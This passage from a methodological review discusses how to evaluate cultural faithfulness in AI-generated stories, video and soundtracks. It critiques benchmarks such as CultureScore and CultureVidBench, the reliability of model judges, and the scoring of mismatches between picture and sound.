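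The second experiment gave PaLM 2 prompts like "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Of 280 answers, 49% named a city in Southern Europe and 41% one in Western Europe. None named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa. South Asia appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey. Both models have long been superseded, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The raters were all recruited in India and may not have known the other places well.

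The design of the second experiment is still useful. A recommendation has to name a place, so the model can't leave that detail out, and the evaluator can count answers as if they were pictures. The descriptions could leave out cultural details, so the team compared continents to learn from what was missing. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison seems to assume every place should ideally get an equal amount of cultural detail. Qadri, Davani and colleagues never state that ideal, and people in Lagos or Nairobi might want something else.

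### The language and the reader

Unlike an image without writing, a story can contain language errors as well as cultural ones. Bhagat and colleagues found 56% more errors in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil stories than in English ones, and about four times as many in nine languages with less text available for training. Most of the increase came from spelling, grammar and word choice. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages, which the team attributes to the stories containing fewer cultural items. An evaluator who counted only cultural inaccuracies would wrongly conclude that the models portray Indian life better in those nine languages than in English.

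The intended reader also affects what counts as a fault. The story with the pakhala explained it in brackets as "fermented rice". This helps a foreigner, but a reader from Odisha may feel the story was written for someone else. Bhatt and Diaz named an audience in their prompts, such as a Japanese child, which is a different task from writing about Japan. They also had to add "in English", because GPT-3.5 otherwise often answered in the country's main language. Evaluators of prose should therefore record the languages of the prompt and the output, along with the intended reader, and choose judges who match that reader.

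### Reading in place of counting

Group discussion needs almost no change for text. Bhagat and colleagues formed groups of three people from neighbouring regions, who read the stories alone, commented in a shared document and then talked. Discussion has the same advantage for prose as for images. A participant in the image workshops that Qadri and colleagues held in Sri Lanka said that five people would each notice something different in the same image, and everyone would look more keenly the next time.

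Marking up a story takes longer than rating a picture. Bhagat and colleagues paid each of their 108 readers for two hours to mark up five stories, or 24 minutes per story. At that rate, one person would need 120 hours for 300 stories, compared with 75 minutes for 300 quick picture ratings. Shorter texts would take less time, but they also leave out more.

The time readers spend on a story lets them criticise it more precisely. When one story described Carnatic music drifting from a temple in Kerala, a reader objected that the early-morning music there is called sopanam. Someone from another state could easily have missed this lack of specificity. Another story claimed that a complex kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, showed that the woman who drew it was educated. Kolams are real, and the objection was to the link with education. Judgements of specificity and connotation carry over well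 to text because readers can point to the words they object to.

Readers can't point to what a text leaves out, so researchers need to ask about omissions separately. Evaluators could list what they expect before reading, as Kiden and colleagues' groups did for images. Or the researcher could delete the place names and ask local readers where the story is set. If people from Lahore can't tell a story set there from one set in Karachi or London, it is probably generic, even if every sentence is correct. An AmaXhosa participant in Ochieng and colleagues' study described such a story as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

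Evaluators can also compare many outputs in text, as long as they use matched prompts. A Kashmiri participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops wanted pictures of Kashmiri women to include some without hijabs and some who weren't Muslim. An evaluator can count the headscarves in a set of pictures. For text, an evaluator can request 100 stories about a wedding in Lahore and 100 about one in Leeds, then count how many mention religion. If 60 of the Lahore stories do and only five of the Leeds stories do, the model is evidently more likely to mention religion when the wedding is in Lahore, though the counts don't show how religious the couples are. People from both cities can then discuss whether it should be.

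## Moving an image test to video: gestures, order and rhythm

A language model can tell the story of a wedding without describing the bride's dress, but an image or video generator has to show it. A video generator also has to show how the bride moves, what happens first and how quickly. *CultureScore*, by researchers at MIT, Netflix and the Quebec AI institute Mila, tests video generators with scenes from CulturalFrames, which Nayak and colleagues built to evaluate still pictures.

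### From a picture prompt to nine questions

The team started with 981 CulturalFrames prompts from ten countries. With the help of a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they adapted the prompts and split each one into three parts:

- Identity is who appears and what they look like, including their clothes.
- Behavior is what they do, including their gestures and expressions.
- Context is the setting and its social arrangements, such as a family eating around a cloth spread on the floor.

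For example, the prompt "Indian family greeting elder with feet-touching gesture at home" breaks down into an Indian family (Identity), the greeting with its gesture (Behavior) and an Indian home (Context).

These parts identify where a judge should look in a scene, whereas the five dimensions from Qadri and colleagues' workshops describe what can be wrong with it. The scheme doesn't cover connotation. The team measures Identity by appearance, clothes and demographic markers, and acknowledges that this risks reinforcing stereotypes. The scoring could also reward a stereotype, because if a question describes how people from a country typically look, a generator that gives all of them that look will score well.

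Each prompt has three versions. The base prompt is short and names the country. The extended prompt adds a description of each part, which a language model writes after being told to follow the Oxford Dictionary. The third version is the base prompt without the country's name. The team ran all 2,943 prompts through two generators, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2, to make five-second clips. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast was too expensive to run on every prompt, so they used about a tenth of them and made 288 four-second clips. The three generators produced 6,174 clips in total.

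To score the clips, Gemini wrote 9,288 yes-or-no questions in which "yes" always means that the clip is faithful. The team told it to describe what the judge should look for. For example, a question describes a kimono with the left side wrapped over the right and wide, square-cut sleeves, rather than just calling it traditional. This shifts some of the need for cultural knowledge from the judge to the model that writes the questions. A further automatic check, on whether the cultural details were real, left 8,811 questions, about nine per prompt.

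The judge is a multimodal model called Qwen3-VL-235B, which takes in a clip and answers each question about it. The score for each part is the percentage of "yes" answers, and the overall score is the average of the three:

CultureScore = (Identity + Behavior + Context) / 3

This rule gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing rubric for the saree. A clip might show the right people in the right room but have them shake hands where the prompt asks for a namaste. If it fails every Behavior question and passes the rest, it still scores (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 67%, higher than any generator's average in the study. Gemini also gave each question a weight from 1 to 10 so that critical elements could count for more, but the published scores are unweighted averages.

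### Why a still picture can't answer the new questions

The instructions require every Behavior question to cover the sequence, duration, physics or progression of a movement. One example is whether a person pouring starts with the vessel low, raises it smoothly and lowers it again without breaking the stream.

A single picture can show the vessel high or low but not both. Three frames, two with the vessel low and one with it high, are not enough if the judge doesn't know their order, because they could also come from someone who starts high and then stays low. If the frames are in order, the judge can confirm that the vessel went up and came down, but not that the stream stayed unbroken between frames. The judge therefore needs frames that are both in order and close together. The judge can't answer the question from an average of CLIP similarities over five frames, as in the MAVEN benchmark.

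Rhythm is even harder to judge. For the prompt "Indian woman leading a corporate meeting, colleagues listening", one question is whether her open-handed gestures start from the elbows and match the rhythm of her speech. If a judge receives one frame per second, a gesture that lasts half a second may appear once or not at all.

Questions about Identity and Context rarely need any of this. One good frame can show the kimono's sleeves or an office's walls and furniture. For these questions, a checklist written for pictures could be used on video with little more than an added rule about how long a feature must be visible.

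### The scores

The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for clips made from the extended prompts, with the result for the base prompts in brackets.

| Generator | Identity | Behavior | Context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3 (33.4) | 49.8 (34.0) | 69.3 (47.8) | 56.8 (38.4) |
| LTX-2 | 45.0 (26.8) | 47.0 (30.3) | 62.1 (36.6) | 51.4 (31.2) |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9 (30.0) | 51.9 (35.7) | 59.0 (41.0) | 50.9 (35.6) |

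Every generator scored at least seven points higher on Context than on Behavior or Identity. It is less clear whether Behavior or Identity was harder. The paper calls Behavior the most challenging part and stresses that no generator reached 52% on it, but none reached 52% on Identity either. LTX-2 and Veo both scored lowest on Identity, and only Wan 2.2 scored lowest on Behavior.

Behavior scores also depend heavily on the subject. Averaged over the ten countries, Wan 2.2 scored about 62% on Behavior in greetings but only 42% in religious scenes. It reached 89% for Japanese greetings, and LTX-2 reached 93% for Canadian ones. So the generators seem able to produce a short, common gesture fairly often, despite the low average.

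Extended prompts raised every score. Behavior gained about 16 points with each generator, while Context gained between 18 and 25.5. The team concludes that better prompts help with settings more than with movement. However, according to the paper's appendix, Gemini wrote the questions from the extended prompts, so a generator given the extended prompt had already received much of what the judge would look for. If the extended prompt for a Japanese tea room mentions a hanging scroll and one of the questions is about the scroll, a clip made from the base prompt loses a point for leaving it out, even if no Japanese viewer would miss it. The gains combine better cultural portrayal with plain instruction-following, and the study can't separate them.

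### Removing the country's name

The third version of the prompts leaves out the country to test whether a generator has learned a custom or merely reacts to the country's name. "Muslim Indian family enjoying a halal feast at home" becomes "Muslim family enjoying a halal feast at home". A Turkish or Indonesian family would fit the second prompt just as well, so it would be unfair to mark the clip down for not looking Indian. The team therefore used a classifier to keep only scenes with a strong tie to one country, which left about 48% of the prompts. For example, the classifier should keep a Polish family sharing the opłatek wafer before Christmas Eve dinner and reject a couple meeting at a sports club.

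LTX-2's reported Context score fell from 62.1% to 28.6%, and Veo's fell from 59.0% to 31.4%. The team concludes that the generators rely heavily on country names and have only a surface-level understanding of culture.

These figures, though, compare the shortened prompt with the extended one, which differs from it in two ways. It names the country and it contains the long description. The base prompt makes it possible to separate the two effects. For LTX-2 on Context:

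33.5 points lost = 25.5 from losing the description + 8.0 from losing the name

The description accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. Averaged over the three parts, removing the name alone lowered LTX-2's score by about 6 points and Veo's by about 7, against 27 and 22 in the paper's comparison. The smaller figures are also uncertain. The scores for the base and extended prompts appear to cover all the scenes, while those for the shortened prompts cover only the half that passed the filter. The instructions for shortening a prompt also include an example that drops "Japanese" from a tea ceremony prompt but keeps "in Tokyo", which still identifies the country.

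When the prompt no longer named the country, LTX-2's score fell by an average of 10.6 points on Chinese scenes and 9.9 on Iranian ones, but only 0.2 on Canadian and 0.8 on Chilean ones. The team suggests that Canada and Chile are closer to what the generator produces by default. If it already tends to show a Western living room, removing the word "Canadian" has little effect on the score. This test would be easy to repeat with stories or songs because it changes only the prompt, as long as the evaluator compares prompts that differ only in the country named.

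### Which videos residents preferred

Forty-five people, five from each country except Iran, took part in an online study. All were residents and nationals of the country they judged. For each of three prompts, they watched one clip from each generator and ignored the sound. They said whether a question was a relevant test of the scene, marked the clips for which its answer was "yes", and ranked the clips by cultural faithfulness. They were told not to rank by visual quality.

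The team compared these rankings with their own score and with *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a general quality metric. *VideoScore* is a model trained to predict human ratings of generated clips. It rates visual quality, consistency over time, amount of movement, match with the prompt and factual consistency, each from 1 to 4. None of these is about culture, although the rating for match with the prompt could be lower if a clip showed a handshake when the prompt asked for a namaste.

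| Generator | Residents' average rank (1 is best) | VideoScore | CultureScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1.66 | 2.78 | 50.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.94 | 2.72 | 56.8% |
| LTX-2 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 51.4% |

VideoScore ranked LTX-2 first by a wide margin, but the residents ranked it last. The paper concludes that quality metrics "can actively mislead model selection", and anyone who relied on VideoScore to pick a generator would have chosen poorly here. But the new score, CultureScore, ranked the residents' favorite generator last. The Spearman correlation with the residents' ranking is −0.5 for VideoScore, as the paper reports, and the scores in the table give the same value for CultureScore.

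Neither number is strong evidence, because three generators can be ranked in only six ways, and half of these give a correlation of −0.5 or lower with any given order. Veo's position is also uncertain because its sample is small. Each part of the test included roughly 290 questions about Veo's clips from extended prompts, which gives each of its scores a standard error of about three points, or more if answers about the same clip tend to agree. The half-point gap between Veo and LTX-2 could easily be due to chance. A fairer comparison would score all three generators on the prompts that Veo received.

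The paper nevertheless says that the residents' rankings agree "directionally" with CultureScore. For this comparison it uses the 27 prompts in the human study and redefines the score as the share of questions on which the judge's answer matches the residents' majority. Wan 2.2 scores highest, at 0.656, and residents ranked it second. This is closer to a measure of how often the judge and the residents agree, so a generator could score well with clips that both consider wrong.

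Correlations over individual clips are more informative because they use more data points. The Behavior score had a correlation of 0.25 with the residents' judgements (p = 0.045), Identity 0.21 and Context 0.04. VideoScore's correlation was −0.14, which is compatible with no relationship. The metric therefore seems useless for this purpose, but the evidence that it is negatively correlated with the residents' judgements is weak.

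The team reads the Behavior result as a tentative sign that information about time helps. But UnifiedReward, a model judge that received one still frame from each clip, reached 0.22, which is almost as high. The Behavior result is also one of six that the team tested, and it would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A judge made for pictures may therefore rank culturally faithful videos nearly as well as the new questions about movement do.

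The study also does not establish that good-looking videos are less faithful. He and colleagues trained their metric on clips of one to three seconds from 11 generators available by 2024. The metric may not reliably score how newer generators' videos look, let alone their cultural accuracy. The residents may also have favoured Veo partly because its videos looked good, regardless of the instructions.

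### Weak generators, weak judges or poor questions

A Behavior score near 50% can have three causes, and each needs a different fix. The generators may get the movements wrong, the judge may fail to detect them, or the questions may be about movements that people in the country don't associate with the scene.

Independent evidence suggests that the generators are partly responsible. *CultureVidBench* tested seven generators, using human raters as well as a model judge, and also found that objects were generally easier to produce than social practices and rituals. The gap between greetings and religious scenes is consistent with this, since many rituals have more steps than a greeting such as a bow.

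The judge is a more serious problem. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos with the same people and objects but different timing, such as somebody shaking a cup and somebody holding it still. Each pair has two questions whose correct answers differ between the videos. Qwen3-VL-235B, the same model family and size as the CultureScore judge, answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50% and people reached 99.3%. It got all four answers right for only 25.8% of pairs, compared with 98.2% for people. For pairs testing speed, force and other qualities of a movement, it did so only 12.7% of the time, not far above the 6.3% expected from guessing, so its answers about rhythm deserve little trust.

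The yes-or-no format may make matters worse. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller model from the same family. When asked which of two events came first, the model was right 64% of the time. When it had to judge one description at a time as true or false, it told the correct order from the reversed one only 52% of the time, although it still recognised in more than 90% of cases which events had occurred. It did much better on five-second clips of colliding objects, which are as long as the clips in CultureScore but far simpler than a religious ceremony.

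Other video models have similar trouble. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Which Way Did It Move?*, and most were close to chance at saying whether a single shape moved left, right, up or down. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.5%, where guessing gives 25%. According to *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), models describe reversed videos as playing forward. A model with that fault, used as a judge, could accept a ritual shown in reverse as faithful.

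An unreliable judge doesn't simply lower the scores, however. Let *p* be the share of questions that the clips truly satisfy, and *a* the chance that the judge is right about any one of them. The reported share is then:

reported = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

With *a* = 0.669, the judge would report a true share of 80% as 60%, and a true share of 20% as 40%. Every score moves towards 50%, and the three Behavior scores were close to that. This can't be the full explanation, because the formula never gives less than 33%, and LTX-2 scored 30% on Behavior with the base prompts and 27% without country names. Something in the clips evidently affected the judge's answers, and it may have been objects and postures more than movement.

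The residents' answers raise doubts about the questions. On average, residents found 84.2% of the Context questions relevant, 78.3% of the Identity questions, and 69.0% of the Behavior questions. The Behavior figure was 93.3% in Germany and 44.4% in Japan, but these national figures come from only five people and three prompts per country, and the raters agreed only moderately. Still, the automatic check had approved about 95% of all questions. It tested whether the cultural details in a question were real, but a real detail may not be sensible to look for in a particular scene.

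The origin of the prompts may explain much of this. Nayak and colleagues selected scenes that local people would recognise in a still picture, so the scenes didn't need any characteristic movement. In one example from the instructions for splitting prompts, Germans watch a New Year's concert on television, and the Behavior part is just "Watching". Gemini still has to write questions about how the action unfolds over time. For the Indian woman leading a meeting, it came up with gestures that start from the elbows, but it is hard to see why keeping her hands on the table would make her less Indian.

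Some questions also combine several conditions. The pouring question has four: a low start, a smooth rise, a return and an unbroken stream. If a generator got each right 85% of the time, and the errors were independent, 52% of its clips would pass (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Questions about settings can also combine conditions, but a sequence always has several steps.

Finally, residents who watched the clips did not find Behavior harder than Context. On what the paper calls answer accuracy, Identity questions reached 63.0%, Behavior 53.7% and Context 51.2%. The sample is small, but it does not show the large advantage that Context has in the automatic scores. That advantage may therefore come partly from the judge, which can recognise a setting from a single frame.

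On this evidence, it would be a mistake to read 50% as meaning that half the gestures were wrong. Three inexpensive checks would help to separate the causes:

1. Film people in the country doing what the prompt describes, and ask residents the Behavior questions about the footage. If real greetings and meetings fail, the questions are at fault.
2. Play clips backwards and give them to the judge. If it answers a question about order in the same way for both versions, it isn't using the order.
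3. Let residents answer the remaining questions about the generated clips. What still fails is the generator's doing.

Gemini 3 Pro was a better judge than Qwen3-VL-235B in the *TimeBlind* tests, where it got 48.2% of the pairs right, and newer models may be better still. Results also depend on the frame rate. Qwen3-VL-235B got 25.8% of the pairs right at one frame per second, 35.0% at five and 26.5% at ten. Evaluators should choose the frame rate by testing and report it with the scores.

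### What the team could reuse

The team reused the image test's scenes, countries and topics for video almost unchanged, and adapted the prompts mostly automatically. They didn't have to find local people to approve hundreds of new scenes, but they also kept scenes in which nothing in particular has to happen. A team that wants to test movement should choose prompts for that purpose, such as visitors taking off their shoes before they enter a temple, and ask local people what order of actions they expect.

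The questions about people's appearance and surroundings could have come from an image test, and a judge could answer most of them from one good frame. For video, the team had to add questions about sequence and a judge that accepts video, and the evidence is weakest for these two additions. The formula didn't need to change because it only averages answers.

Local people rated every picture for CulturalFrames, but in the video study residents rated only 81 of the 6,174 clips, and a model judged the rest. It would be safer to use more human raters for video than for pictures, at least until someone shows that a model can tell a ritual from the same ritual in reverse.

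## Video with visible writing and a soundtrack: scoring several channels at once

Many videos have a soundtrack and visible writing, such as a festival banner, and either can be wrong when the picture is right. *CultureVidBench* has separate criteria for picture, writing and sound. The residents who ranked clips for *CultureScore* ignored the sound. In the MAVEN benchmark, Li and colleagues scored still frames without sound, although two-thirds of their prompts concern music or dance, with subjects such as the erhu, the banjo and the Romanian Hora.

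### Objects in use and rituals in steps

The team, based mainly in Singapore, collected 828 cultural elements, including dishes, greetings, games and wedding customs, from the Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia. The elements cover 12 countries on six continents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote three candidate prompts for each element, and two people checked and revised them. Of the final 1,000 prompts, 272 concern material culture, 386 social practices and performances, and 342 rituals and ceremonies.

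Each category has its own template. Prompts about objects always include an action, so the prompt for Dutch cheese describes a market vendor cutting large wheels into slices. Prompts about rituals combine two steps, such as a couple at an Indian wedding sitting near a sacred fire and offering items into the flames. These templates avoid a weakness of prompts borrowed from image tests, which don't require anything in particular to happen. Some prompts also ask for writing or sound, such as a Christmas banner in the United States or an Afrobeats performance in Nigeria.

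The team ran all the prompts through seven generators, which made 7,000 clips of five or six seconds. Four of the generators also produce sound. For the human evaluation, the team drew 168 prompts, one for each of 14 aspects of culture in each country. Three people from each country, recruited online, watched their country's 98 clips with the sound on and rated them from 1 to 5. In total, people rated 1,176 clips, compared with 81 for *CultureScore*. The team screened raters by nationality, residence and language, but a rater from Ethiopia may still not know a ritual from another part of the country.

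### Scores on eight criteria

The table gives the average human scores for three commercial generators and the range for four open ones (LTX-2.3, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2). Of the open ones, only LTX-2.3 has sound.

| Criterion | Question | Veo 3.1 Fast | HappyHorse 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Open generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural element | Is the dish, gesture or ritual correct? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.36–0.49 |
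| Cultural consistency | Is the clip free of things from other cultures? | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.39–0.51 |
| Visible text | Is the writing correct and appropriate? | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.10–0.18 |
| Audio | Does the sound suit the cultural context? | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Subject | Are the right people there? | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Action | Do they do what the prompt says? | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.41–0.51 |
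| Realism | Does it look like a real video? | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Visual quality | Is it clear and pleasant to watch? | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.49–0.64 |

The team rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1, apparently as (mark − 1) / 4. Dividing by 5 would make the lowest possible score 0.2, but one average is 0.10. By that formula, Veo's 0.77 for cultural elements is about 4.1 out of 5, or "good" in the raters' instructions, and its 0.43 for visible text is about 2.7, between "poor" and "fair".

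*CultureVidBench* concludes that generators follow prompts and produce good-looking videos but struggle with culture. The best generators struggle mainly with the cultural side of visible writing. Veo scored about as well on cultural elements as it did on visual quality, and better than it did on realism. People ranked Veo, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2.3 in the same order as in the smaller *CultureScore* study, which used a slightly older version of LTX.

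Raters generally gave higher cultural scores to material culture, especially architecture, clothing and food, than to social practices and rituals. Every generator's clips of Eskista, an Ethiopian dance, scored poorly. Most showed Ethiopian performers dancing in a plausible setting, but without the rapid shoulder shaking that distinguishes the dance. In the tea ceremony at a Chinese wedding, the couple kneel before their parents and serve them tea. The three commercial generators got the serving roughly right, while the open ones got steps wrong or added Western wedding clothes.

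The United States was among the countries with the best cultural scores, and Ethiopia and Malaysia were among those with the worst. Nigeria also scored badly, particularly with the open generators. For Hari Raya, a major Malaysian festival, several generators produced decorations that looked like Christmas. These national scores come from a model judge, so they are only as reliable as the judge is in each country.

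Raters selected "not applicable" when a clip had no writing or no culture-related sound, and the writing and sound scores exclude those ratings. This is reasonable for a silent meal, but a wedding without music is not penalized under the audio criterion either. A generator could also raise its average writing score by producing writing only when it is likely to get it right. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the expected writing or music was present.

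### Bad spelling or the wrong culture

Raters gave a single mark for whether writing was correct and culturally appropriate, so a low mark could reflect a failure of either. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested spelling separately in *VTR-Bench*. They gave 11 video generators 300 prompts that specify exact wording and where it should appear. A model transcribed the writing in each clip, and the team calculated the word error rate, which is the number of words that would have to be added, removed or replaced, divided by the number requested and capped at 1.

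The best generator, Wan 3.0, had an error rate of 0.25 overall and 0.34 on cultural scenes, its worst category. Kling 3.0 had an error rate of 0.98 overall, even though it met 79% of the requirements for the scene and its movement. These prompts are much harder than a request for a banner, because half of them ask for more than 100 words or symbols. Still, the results show that a generator can get a scene mostly right and be unable to spell the text in it.

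The examples in *CultureVidBench* also suggest that spelling is a large part of the problem. Banners in the American Christmas clips were often misspelt or unreadable, although generators handled the rest of the scene well. An evaluator could mark the language and script, the spelling and the wording separately. A misspelt Hari Raya greeting in Malay would then fail only on spelling, while a correctly spelt "Merry Christmas" in the same scene would fail on wording, which is the cultural mistake.

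### A judge that can hear

To score clips on a larger scale, the team used model judges. If a judge forms one general impression of a clip, a blurry picture may lower its marks for culture as well. The team tried to prevent this by splitting the judging into three steps:

1. The judge states what the clip should show, based on the prompt and the country.
2. It describes the relevant things that the clip does show.
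3. It gives a mark from 1 to 5 with a short reason.

One clip was supposed to show a woman in Russia putting pelmeni, which are small, ear-shaped dumplings, on a plate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified large, crescent-shaped dumplings with crimped edges. It scored the cultural element 2 and the woman and her action 5 each. Three people's scores averaged 2.3, 5 and 5, respectively. Stating the target made little difference overall, raising Gemini's Spearman correlation with people on cultural elements from 0.616 to 0.629.

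| Criterion | Gemini with people | People with one another | Estimate for a fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural element | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.77 |
| Cultural consistency | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.76 |
| Visible text | 0.702 | 0.694 | 0.78 |
| Audio | 0.431 | 0.583 | 0.69 |

Gemini seems to agree with people almost as well as they agree with one another on cultural elements, and slightly better on writing. However, this probably flatters the judge. The team averaged the marks of the three raters, and an average is less noisy than one person's marks. If any two raters correlate at *r*, a similar fourth rater would correlate with the average of the three at roughly:

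3*r* / √(3 + 6*r*)

The last column of the table applies this formula. If the team compared Gemini with the averages, Gemini did worse than a fourth person would on all four criteria, and did by far its worst on sound. The sound result is also the least certain. If raters scored sound only in the six kinds of scene the paper lists, such as concerts and funerals, each country had at most 24 clips to compare.

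Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, received 16 frames from each clip and no soundtrack, so they couldn't score the audio. GPT-5.4's agreement with people on cultural elements was still slightly higher than Gemini's, at 0.644. Sixteen frames therefore seem to be enough to score that criterion about as well as current judges can, even though it covers gestures and procedures as well as objects. A good result on it isn't evidence that a judge can assess sound.

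Gemini also gave higher average scores than people did in 52 of the 53 combinations of generator and criterion. Its ranking for sound differed from theirs. People rated Veo's sound highest, followed by HappyHorse's and Kling's, while Gemini put HappyHorse first with 0.90, Kling second with 0.81 and Veo third with 0.78. The two sets of averages may not cover the same clips, since people rated only a sample, but it would be risky to choose a generator for its soundtrack on Gemini's scores alone.

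### The right dance to the wrong music

Suppose a prompt asks for dancers at a wedding in India, and the clip shows bhangra, a dance from Punjab, with a soundtrack of Carnatic wedding music from southern India. Both are Indian and suit a wedding, so a rater who compares each with the prompt separately could give both full marks, even though people would not dance bhangra to this music.

None of the eight criteria in *CultureVidBench* specifically covers a mismatch between the picture and the soundtrack. Each channel has to suit the prompt, and *CultureVidBench* instructs raters to answer every question independently. This stops a badly drawn costume from lowering the mark for sound, but it also discourages raters from reporting that the costume and the sound don't belong together. Some may lower the audio mark anyway, because the description of the audio criterion mentions the cultural scene.

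Averaging the two marks can't recover the missing information. Let *f*(P) and *f*(S) be the marks for a Punjabi and a southern Indian picture, and *g*(P) and *g*(S) the marks for the two kinds of music. Then:

[*f*(P) + *g*(P)] + [*f*(S) + *g*(S)] = [*f*(P) + *g*(S)] + [*f*(S) + *g*(P)]

The left side is the total score of the two matching clips, and the right side is the total for the two mismatched clips. The totals are equal whatever the marks are, so matching clips can't score higher on average. Giving the sound more weight doesn't change this. An all-or-nothing rule, like the one for the saree, also fails if each picture and soundtrack passes separately, because all four clips then pass. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) uses a similar structure in a synthetic test, where a hidden variable can be worked out from two channels together but not from either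 one alone.

An evaluator therefore needs to score how well the channels fit together. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) makes the same point about video in general, since neither picture-quality nor sound-quality scores capture consistency between the two. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people gave separate ratings for how well the sound matched the picture, how well each matched the prompt, and how well all three matched. Visible writing adds two more pairs to score, because a banner can conflict with the picture or with the sound.

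It is also better to report the mark for the combination separately. If an evaluator averaged it with the eight existing criteria, a complete mismatch would lower an otherwise perfect score only from 1 to 0.89.

### Words and pictures in five African communities

The best evidence that people notice such conflicts in cultural material comes from the illustrated stories about living with diabetes that Ochieng and colleagues tested, which had words and pictures but no sound. Seven language models wrote the text. The image generator drew each story's first picture and made each later picture by editing the previous one, which helped keep the characters recognisable.

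Participants spent a week practising on 20 stories, then judged about 40 more from their own community. They highlighted passages of text and drew boxes around parts of the pictures. For each passage or box, they recorded whether it felt connected to their community and how strongly it had influenced them. They then scored the whole story from 0 to 100. The 199 stories received 18,805 highlights and boxes. Participants could also listen to recordings of the stories, but they didn't rate the recordings.

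Each community then held three focus groups, one on the stories its members had agreed on, one on those they had disagreed on, and one on the whole set. These discussions revealed conflicts between text and picture, which could suggest different settings, identities or practices.

The study doesn't count conflicts between text and pictures, and its highlighting tool wasn't well suited to recording them, because each mark belonged to either a passage or a picture. If a paragraph describes a village kitchen and the picture shows a city kitchen, both may be familiar to the community, but a participant would have to decide which one to mark as wrong. A tool that let participants draw a line between a passage and part of a picture would record the conflict.

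The following shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Community | Text passages not connected | Picture regions not connected | Average mark for whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 4% | 15% | 76.2 |
| Luo | 11% | 13% | 65.6 |
| AmaXhosa | 21% | 43% | 62.8 |
| Hausa | 15% | 34% | 57.4 |
| Xichangana | 28% | 33% | 24.5 |

AmaXhosa and Xichangana participants rejected almost the same share of everything they highlighted (32% and 31%), but their ratings of whole stories differ by 38 points. Averaging the highlights for text and pictures would have missed most of that difference. One likely reason is that participants can't highlight what is absent, and a Xichangana participant said one story contained no cultural markers at all. However, different people rated each community's stories, and some groups may have used the scale more strictly.

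Five model judges also marked the whole stories and were instructed to penalise mismatches between paragraphs and pictures. Their Pearson correlations with participants' average marks ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories but from 0.26 to 0.40 for AmaXhosa ones. All five marked Xichangana stories 36 to 45 points higher than participants did. Because the judges gave each story one overall mark, we can't tell from these figures whether they detected mismatches.

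The variation between communities is also a reason for caution about the national scores in *CultureVidBench*. The published agreement between Gemini and people is an average over 12 countries, so agreement could be poor in some of them. If Gemini overrates clips about Ethiopia as much as these judges overrated Xichangana stories, the gap between Ethiopia and the United States is larger than it appears.

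### Checking the combination

The quickest way to check whether sound and picture match is to compare their embeddings with an encoder that accepts both, such as ImageBind. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AVC-Reward*, argue that this similarity can stay high when the main subject matches but one event doesn't. The encoder's cultural blind spots are another risk. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP similarity between images and generated stories was higher where people rated cultural authenticity lower. The team suspects that CLIP is biased.

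Wu and colleagues trained a model to list the events in the soundtrack and the picture separately. It then looks in the picture for the source of each sound, and in the soundtrack for the sound each visible event should make. It also classifies the sounds, because different kinds need different checks. For example, a drumbeat should coincide with the drummer's hand movement, while background music doesn't need a visible source. The model gives separate scores for the overall scene, the timing, and details such as whether a sound fits the material that makes it.

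The team compared several methods with human ratings of 706 clips, most of them AI-generated. The last column covers only pairs of clips that people had rated clearly differently. Guessing would be right on half of these pairs.

| Method | Spearman correlation with people | Correct choice between two clips |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.154 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.118 | 62% |
| AVC-Reward | 0.244 | 73% |
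| People with one another | 0.497 | 92% |

All the correlations are low, partly because most clips had a consistent overall scene, which left only finer differences to rank. But Gemini, the main judge in *CultureVidBench*, also did poorly on the clearer pairs. The clips don't test culture, but a judge that often fails to identify which of two soundtracks fits its picture better is unlikely to detect music from the wrong region.

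The cultural fit between music and picture can be a separate criterion. For *HarmonySet* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2025), three annotators labelled each of 48,328 short online videos for how the music relates to the picture in rhythm, theme, emotion and cultural relevance. The labels for the match in content include "strongly related", "unrelated" and "conflicting". The last two would also be worth distinguishing for culture. For example, neutral piano music behind a bhangra is unrelated to the dance, while music from another region's wedding conflicts with it.

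However, not every unexpected combination is a mistake. Bhosale, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIBE* that background music as different as acoustic guitar, lo-fi beats and suspenseful piano could suit the same video. A cultural criterion should therefore specify whether the people in the scene can hear the music. Music they are dancing to has to suit the dance, but much more is acceptable if only the viewer hears it. Some prompts, including most of those in MAVEN, also ask for a mixture.

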